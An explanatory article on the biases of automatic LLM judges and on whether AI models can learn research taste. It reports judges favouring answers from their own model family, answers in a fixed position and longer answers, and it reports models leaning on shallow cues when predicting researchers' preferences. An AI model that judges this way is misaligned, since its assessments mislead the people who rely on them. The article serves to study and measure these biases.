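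A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that called stories perfect at random would be right 25% of the time. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 52% of the time. The models' suggestions were mostly sensible, but they often missed a story's biggest problem and commented on smaller ones. Newer models may do better, and the same stories could be used to test human raters. A judge who did well on this test would have shown that she notices damage, but she might still be unable to tell a competent story from an excellent one.

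### Verdicts that depend on order, length and family

Some biases in automatic judges are easy to measure because they involve things that should make no difference. The simplest example is the order of two answers. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families of older, freely downloadable models compare answers in both orders. Swapping the answers changed 55.4% of the verdicts.

Random error can't explain a figure that high. Suppose a judge ignores order but is unsure, and picks answer A with probability p each time. The chance that its two verdicts differ is

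2p(1 − p)

This is at most 50%, when the judge picks at random. But a judge that always picks the first answer will contradict itself every time. The judges in this study chose the first answer about 78% of the time.

Other judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries where a judge's verdict depended on their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs and favoured the second position in 87% of them and the first in one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and favoured the second position less strongly.

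The direction of the bias can differ between tests of the same model. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure the bias once and subtract it from every later result.

The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This removes the advantage of position, but more than half of the comparisons by Awuni's judges would become ties, including some in which one answer was better. Developers can also train a judge to be more consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge for giving the right verdict and for repeating it when the order changes. Rewarding consistency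 alone would not be enough, because a judge could be consistent by always preferring the longer answer.

The same survey reports that order matters most when two answers are close in quality, so the bias is a particular problem when comparing the best models, whose answers are often similar. Order can also affect judges that score answers one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scores and criteria in a rubric affects a judge's marks. It proposes varying the order systematically and combining the results.

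According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, automatic judges also prefer longer answers, even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. One way to test for this bias is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether its score rises. A preference for longer answers alone doesn't prove the bias, because they often contain more useful information. The guide suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting all answers to the same length, though cutting could remove the part that made an answer better.

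Automatic judges may also favour their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found this bias to some extent in every model it studied, all of which handle images as well as text. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. To account for this, Awuni and colleagues had different judges compare the same answers. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers from other models in their own family. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

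| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The Llama figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding. A simpler method would compare how often each judge chose its own family's answers with how often it chose the others. That method makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The difference between judges remained after the researchers allowed for answer length and people's opinions of the answers.

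Models may prefer answers from their own family partly because the text is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and these probabilities were about twice as high for answers from the judge's own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference. People also tended to prefer paintings they had often seen in books.

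### Calibrating an automatic judge to experts

Developers can try to make a model apply an expert standard of quality instead of its own. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this for answers about news and politics. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives further details of the same work.

Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals first assess AI answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. A smaller group turns the interviews into guidelines with defined categories. Other experts try out the guidelines, and the group rewrites any parts those experts interpret differently. Experts then separately label a set of examples, and a senior expert settles disagreements. At this point the guidelines are final.

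The developers then run the automatic judge on the labelled examples, find where its ratings differ from the experts', and revise its instructions or the program around it. They repeat this until the judge's agreement with the experts stops improving or matches the experts' agreement with each other. Finally, they test the judge on new examples. This resembles training a human marker with sample essays, except that the developers rewrite the instructions while the underlying model stays the same.

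One of the judge's tasks is to sort the sources that an answer cites into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts revised the guidelines with a set of examples in view, which raised alpha on those examples from 0.74 to 0.82. Two experts who had not helped to write the guidelines reached 0.83 on new examples, which suggests that the gain was not limited to the original ones.

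The judge's own results use a measure called F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of items the judge puts in a category that really belong there, according to the experts. Recall is the share of items belonging in the category that the judge finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose experts say that 10 of 100 sources are under state control. A judge flags eight sources, seven of them correctly. Its precision is 7/8, its recall is 7/10, and its F1 for state-controlled sources is 0.78. It also has an F1 for the other sources. The two scores can be combined in a plain average, which counts both categories equally, or in a weighted average, which gives the more common category more influence. The table compares this judge with one that never flags anything.

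| | Correct out of 100 | F1, state-controlled | F1, other sources | Weighted average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags eight** | 96 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| **Flags none** | 90 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The second judge is useless for finding state-controlled sources but still gets a weighted average of 0.85. Forum AI's judge had a weighted F1 of 0.97 for state control and a plain average of 0.95, so it could clearly find these sources. For source type, its weighted F1 was 0.81 and its plain average was 0.75, which suggests that it did worse on the less common types. A separate judge that decided whether answers were politically neutral had a weighted F1 of 0.86.

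Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build judges of source quality without the experts' guidelines or labels. The guided judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad much more often than the unguided ones did, with a kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.30 and 0.03. But the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source, and the unguided agents had to guess them. The result shows that a judge needs to know the standard, much as grant reviewers did better after watching a video that explained what the numbers on the scale meant. It doesn't show that the experts' standard is better than one the agents might invent.

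The guided judge's success on individual sources also didn't carry over fully to whole answers. Its scores for how well each answer used sources correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores, although this was more than twice the correlation for either unguided judge. Averaging scores over many answers would help when comparing models, but wouldn't remove a consistent bias towards the kind of source one model tends to cite.

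### Comparing scores across questions

An automatic judge may rank the answers to each question well but still give scores that mean different things for different questions. The best of ten poor answers can get the same score as the best of ten excellent ones. Wine competitions have a similar problem when different juries taste different wines.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, tried to solve this for judges that assess how relevant documents are to a search. The judge first compares the documents for one search with each other, which produces a tournament score for each. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether the topic is right to whether the treatment is thorough. These questions are the same for every search, so they can serve as a common standard. The method adjusts the scores for each search by

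common score = τ × tournament score + α

The value of α moves all of a search's scores up or down, and τ stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. The method chooses both to fit the answers to the five questions as well as possible. The chance that a document passes one of the questions is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(common score − β)))

where β is how hard the question is to pass and γ is how sharply it separates better documents from worse ones. For "Does it explicitly and directly answer the query?", β was 0.71 and γ was 1.16 in one set of tests. Suppose the best document in each of two searches has a tournament score of 2, and τ is 1 for both. If α is 0 for the first search, its document has an 82% chance of passing. If α is −3 for the second, its document has a common score of −1 and only a 12% chance of passing.

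To test the method, 46 people graded documents without seeing the judge's scores. Across searches, the adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's average score and the average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The adjustment never changes the order of documents within a search, so it can't lower a document that the judge has ranked too high. The same model also answers the yes-or-no questions, so a bias that affects all its answers could remain. Relevance is easier to define than good prose, so judging writing would need its own questions and a new comparison with human grades.

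### Why matching the experts is not enough

A test of agreement with experts can't reveal the experts' own mistakes. The guidelines in *NewsBench* classify Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, and a judge's high F1 only means that it follows this panel's distinction. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

If the judge departs from the experts only in ways unrelated to the truth, then

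judge's accuracy = judge's correlation with experts × experts' correlation with the truth

A judge that correlates at 0.90 with experts whose labels correlate at 0.80 with the truth will correlate with the truth at 0.72. Matching the experts perfectly would raise this to only 0.80. The judge could still be more accurate than an individual expert who applies the standard erratically, as Lewis Goldberg's statistical models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. But it would reproduce any prejudice in the labels.

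A test against expert labels marks an automatic judge wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts, even if the judge is right. Wilde and colleagues found signs of this when experts checked whether claims in AI answers were true. The experts often disagreed with each other (alpha was only 0.39), mainly because some were stricter than others about claims such as "most states" holding a certain view. The automatic judge often rejected claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these claims and decided that in 60% of cases the judge had been right or had found a real ambiguity. In one such case, an AI answer said that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some had not.

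This review covered just one kind of disagreement, so it could only improve the judge's record. It would have missed false claims that both the judge and the experts accepted.

The choice of judge may also have affected the comparison between models. The factuality judge ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Of the four models it assessed, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with no false claims found in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 57.1% for Grok 4.3. These gaps are larger than the family preferences that Awuni and colleagues measured, and the judge could look up evidence, so GPT-5.5 may well have been the most accurate. However, a judge that makes the same factual errors as a model could miss them. Repeating the comparison with judges from other families would show how much this matters.

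A judge can also reach high agreement with experts mostly by getting easy items right. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs one answer is obviously better, and in the other 20 the answers are close in quality. One judge agrees with the experts on all 80 easy pairs and 10 of the close ones, for a total of 90. Another agrees with them on 72 easy pairs and 16 close ones, for a total of 88. The first judge scores higher but does no better than chance on the close pairs, which are the ones that matter for choosing between two good models.

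In the study of damaged stories, human raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a model's feedback contained praise or suggestions (alpha = 0.95), but much less on whether following the suggestions would improve the story (alpha = 0.40). Rashkin and colleagues reported the two figures separately. Averaging them would have been misleading, because the high agreement on the easy question would have made the raters look much better at judging feedback than they were.

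## Can research taste be learned, by people or by AI models?

Research taste is the ability to tell which research questions, ideas and plans are worth pursuing. Testing an idea can take months, so researchers can't try most of the ideas they have. AI models that do research on their own also have to choose which ideas to test. Matching expert labels is a less reliable goal for judging research ideas than for judging news sources or school essays, because experts are also guessing how an untested idea will turn out.

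### How researchers say they learn it

People who train researchers often describe taste as a mixture of intuition and knowledge. Intuition is the quick sense that an idea is promising or a dead end, and a researcher develops it by seeing the outcomes of many different ideas. Knowledge of the field's concepts and past results lets her explain that feeling, or overrule it when she remembers that a similar method failed.

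Research rarely offers the quick, plentiful feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. A researcher who finishes three projects a year will see 30 outcomes in ten years, whereas the students who learned to recognise hip fractures saw hundreds of X-rays in under an hour. A researcher may find out within a day that she designed an experiment badly, but may take years to find out that she chose a bad problem. She will therefore probably become good at designing experiments long before she is good at choosing problems.

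Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) suggests ways for AI researchers to get more feedback. A student can list her ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. She can also notice when somebody else publishes an idea she once had, and compare the results with what she expected. Olah also recommends that researchers ask others how they choose problems, read the history of science, and consider where their own research community has been wrong. He accepts that these exercises give worse feedback than carrying out an idea, but a student can get far more feedback this way.

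A student who practises on her mentor's ratings learns to predict her mentor, who may be wrong. Other people's results are a better guide to whether she was right. She could also cover up the results of each paper she reads and predict them first, which would give her dozens of checks in a month, but she would have to remember that failed experiments are less likely to be published.

All this advice comes from practitioners' own experience, not from trials. Olah thinks his taste improved and that the exercises have occasionally helped people he mentored, but he had no comparison group. He calls the article a rough note he might not stand by after more thought. Some researchers who replied to him gave the opposite advice. Christian Szegedy said most of his errors came from listening to mentors' criticisms, and most of his best work began with ideas everybody had dismissed. Olah saw some truth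 in this but warned of survivorship bias. Researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. The same bias affects successful researchers who credit their mentors.

A trial could settle some of this by randomly assigning half of a group of doctoral students to make weekly predictions and learn the results. After a year, both halves would predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments.

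### How far safety researchers agree about proposals

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured how far AI safety researchers agree about research proposals, and whether AI models can predict their preferences. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal. They saw three proposals at a time, all responding to the same question, and scored each from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

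The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had taken no part in that person's discussion. The table shows how often they agreed on which of two proposals was better; chance agreement would be 50%.

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
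|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 56% | 46% |
| **Medium** | 49% | 42% |
| **Strong** | 59% | 68% |
| **All** | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which fell from 53% to 49%. Only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion clearly beat chance. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of them from one researcher, so the rise from 59% could easily be luck. Baig and colleagues found that averaging partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57%, which they take as a sign that talking added information. That is plausible, but there are too few comparisons to show it.

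Agreement of 53% is compatible with the researchers having modest skill, although it doesn't prove that they had any. Two judges who were each right 62% of the time would agree 53% of the time if their errors were independent.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
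| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or missing knowledge, problems that a conversation can often fix. Experiments could in principle settle the disagreements about facts. Only about a fifth were clearly about what makes research good, so training everyone to weigh the criteria the same way would have left most of the disagreements unresolved.

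### Predicting the researchers' preferences

To test AI models on pairs of proposals with a clear winner, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the chosen winner 77% of the time.

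That figure is uncertain. Many pairs contained proposals written for different questions, and often no second person had rated both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues had to compare one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, which probably lowers agreement because some people score more harshly. But they checked their filters on the same ratings, so luck may have raised agreement. Without the four most common proposals, agreement was about 70%. One researcher chose the winner in about 40% of the pairs, so the test partly measures how well a model can predict that researcher's taste.

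Baig and colleagues describe the 77% figure as expert human performance, but it measures agreement, not accuracy. If two equally good judges make independent errors and agree 77% of the time, each could be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the chosen winners 87% of the time, so a model could in principle score higher than 77%.

The 19 models they tested, all released by July 2026, scored much lower. Claude Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. If 19 models had each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

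Showing models the researchers' earlier ratings gave mixed results. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, models often relied on simple clues, such as which techniques a particular researcher had liked before, as a student might after studying a teacher's past marks.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions to focus on the proposal's merits. For 18 pairs of proposals that responded to the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points.

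In another test, the five models picked the more novel and the more important proposal in each pair. Their novelty picks correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but had little connection with the models' own preferences. Those closely matched the models' importance picks, which had little connection with the researchers' preferences. The models could apparently detect differences in novelty that mattered to the researchers, but did not give them the same weight. If so, part of what the models need to learn may be the researchers' standard, as a new examiner does.

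### Training a model on citations

Ten researchers took many hours to produce 92 usable pairs. Citations offer millions of comparisons, because a researcher who cites a paper has found it worth mentioning. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train models to judge research. They paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, all published by the end of 2024, and counted the one with clearly more citations as better. More than four fifths of the 720,341 pairs came from physics.

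During training, the model reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The model answers each pair eight times, and the training method compares the eight attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The method makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on whether the model picked the right paper, not on the reasons it gave.

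The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, new pairs from the same period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |

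The model learned something that carried over to later papers, so it can't simply have memorised which ones were famous. Its gain in biology, which the source of the training papers didn't cover, was smaller and came from only 160 pairs. Training on computer science alone also helped with mathematics and physics. But GPT-5.4, a larger general model, did nearly as well without any of this training, scoring 81.6% on the first test.

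Tong and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the model picked the correct paper in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. Their smallest model's score rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. It must have been choosing mostly by position at first, so much of its improvement came from becoming consistent. Some of the larger model's improvement may also have come from becoming more consistent.

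### Do citations only measure popularity?

Famous authors and fashionable topics attract citations, and useful software can be cited thousands of times without containing a new idea. Tong and colleagues tested the first two explanations using 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and 245 pairs on similar topics. Training still improved their two main models by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets, so an author's fame or a broad choice of topic can't account for all of the gain.

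The result for reviewers' scores is better evidence that the model learned something about quality, because reviewers are supposed to judge the paper itself. But the test was easy, because each pair contained one of the year's highest-rated papers and one of its lowest-rated. The model also got much better at predicting online attention, which Tong and colleagues say does not measure scientific quality. We would expect both results if the model had learned what makes an abstract appealing.

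A harder test would pair papers with similar citation counts, one whose main result later held up and one whose main result did not, and ask which was better. A model that had learned only to predict popularity would do no better than chance. Researchers could also include important papers that were ignored for years, since Tong and colleagues accept that early citation counts can miss them.

They also used a trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. After training, the larger version's ideas beat those of its untrained counterpart in 81.5% of comparisons. But three other AI models made the comparisons by predicting which idea would collect more citations, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

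### What happens when someone tries the idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either an AI model or a human expert, without saying which. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers each spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the results. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers gave when they saw only the ideas.

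| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers who saw only the ideas scored the AI ones higher than the human ones. Among reviewers who saw the results, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure and ended up below the human ideas' scores, although that final difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw only an idea had often assumed that the method would work, while those who saw the results also noticed missing comparisons, weak measurements and high costs.

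Part of the fall came from changes to the experiments. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluation of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic judges to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main finding.

For research taste, it matters more whether the ideas that scored well beforehand were the ones that succeeded, and there was little sign that they were. Predicted effectiveness correlated with effectiveness after the experiments at only 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. The overall scores before and after correlated at −0.09 and 0.16, respectively. With so few ideas, the true correlations for effectiveness could be as high as about 0.5, and noise in the reviewers' scores would have lowered the measured ones. Still, using the first scores to choose which ideas to fund would have helped little.

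This is a problem for tests based on expert preference. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study also read proposals without seeing results, so a model could match their preferences perfectly and still recommend ideas that fail.

### Training a model on experimental results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results as the correct answers from the start. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers and asked which one had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could also search earlier papers.

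GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. Wen and colleagues too counted an answer as right only if the model gave it with the two options in either order, so guessing afresh each time would have scored only 25%, although they describe the untrained result as no better than guessing. Training may again have improved the model's consistency as well as its ability to judge what works.

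Twenty-five experts in language processing then judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the model's lead could be partly luck. But the experts showed no sign of being able to predict the results, although most had published on the topics they were judging.

Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. But this is only slightly better than chance. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

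A model can also succeed at this task for the wrong reasons. The method that a paper introduces usually beats older ones, so a model could score well by picking the newer idea. But the trained model's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to favour them either. It did seem to rely somewhat on other clues, such as how complicated or specialised an idea was. Wen and colleagues tested 289 possible clues. On average, the model was right 81.3% of the time when a clue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't.

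Unpublished ideas are a better test, because the model can't have read about them. In 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, the trained model was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

More recent work also suggests that models can learn from past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on records of which methods had done best on public leaderboards. The small models predicted winners at least as well as leading general models, but the paper doesn't establish whether they would help researchers choose ideas in practice.

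*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments on AI training and use from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge gained from earlier experiments raised the correlation between their predicted rankings of untried changes and the actual rankings by 0.27. When models could select only a fixed number of experiments over several rounds, this knowledge increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%. In some tests, such knowledge helped more than switching to a different model or allowing more reasoning. This fits the view that taste depends on experience of how experiments turn out, and it suggests that some of that experience transfers between settings.

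### Which answer key to use

Experimental results are the best of these answer keys for predicting whether a method will work, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. But they can't show whether the question was worth asking. A model could predict every benchmark result and still be unable to identify which benchmarks matter. Someone relying on it might keep choosing small, reliable improvements.

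Experts can consider how important research is, but their preferences also reflect mistaken predictions about what will work. Citations reflect the opinions of many more people, but they accumulate slowly and depend partly on what is already popular. The same work can also rate differently on expert preference, citations and benchmark scores. For example, a careful study of a rare but dangerous fault in AI systems might impress safety researchers but attract few citations and improve no benchmark score.

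It may therefore help if researchers wrote down what they expect an experiment to find and, separately, how much each possible finding would matter. Experiments would test the predictions, and experts would be needed only to judge importance. In Baig and colleagues' study, this would have separated disagreements about facts from those about importance. It would also give a student more useful feedback, since a failed experiment would show that her prediction was wrong but not that she had chosen a bad question.

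### Arguments that no experiment can settle

Some research has no results to predict. For example, philosophers can't test by experiment whether a moral theory is correct. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) that people can still judge particular arguments about such questions, and that this is easier than judging the conclusions. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text, how strongly it attacked that target and whether its claims were correct.

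One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The raters scored it between 0.95 and 1. The model Claude Opus 4 accepted the first critique and scored its strength at 0.9.

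People can see the difference between these critiques without deciding whom Bertie should marry. The raters can give a reason that other people can check, which makes their agreement more informative than a shared preference.

Separate scores can also make raters seem to disagree more than they do. One rater scored a critique of a voting system at 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying each rater's two scores gives 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. They agreed about how damaging it was but differed on how much of that came from centrality and how much from strength. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the product when they compare models with people.

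More capable models generally matched the human ratings better, though reasoning at length before answering didn't usually help. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques and nobody else rated more than 211, so these results depend heavily on her judgement. She also reviewed her largest disagreements with the best models, which may have caught mistakes but made her ratings less independent of theirs. AI models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were more often weak, so a model could score fairly well just by recognising AI writing.

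### AI proposals in a real selection round

In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two proposals by an AI model in the first selection round for a research fellowship at Anthropic, where real projects depended on the selectors' choices. The other proposals were by human researchers, and the selectors didn't know that a model had written two of them. One of the model's proposals came 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

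Two proposals are too few to show how good the model's ideas were. But Baig and colleagues had picked these two as the best of 40, so either all 40 were weak or the selectors did not share their taste.
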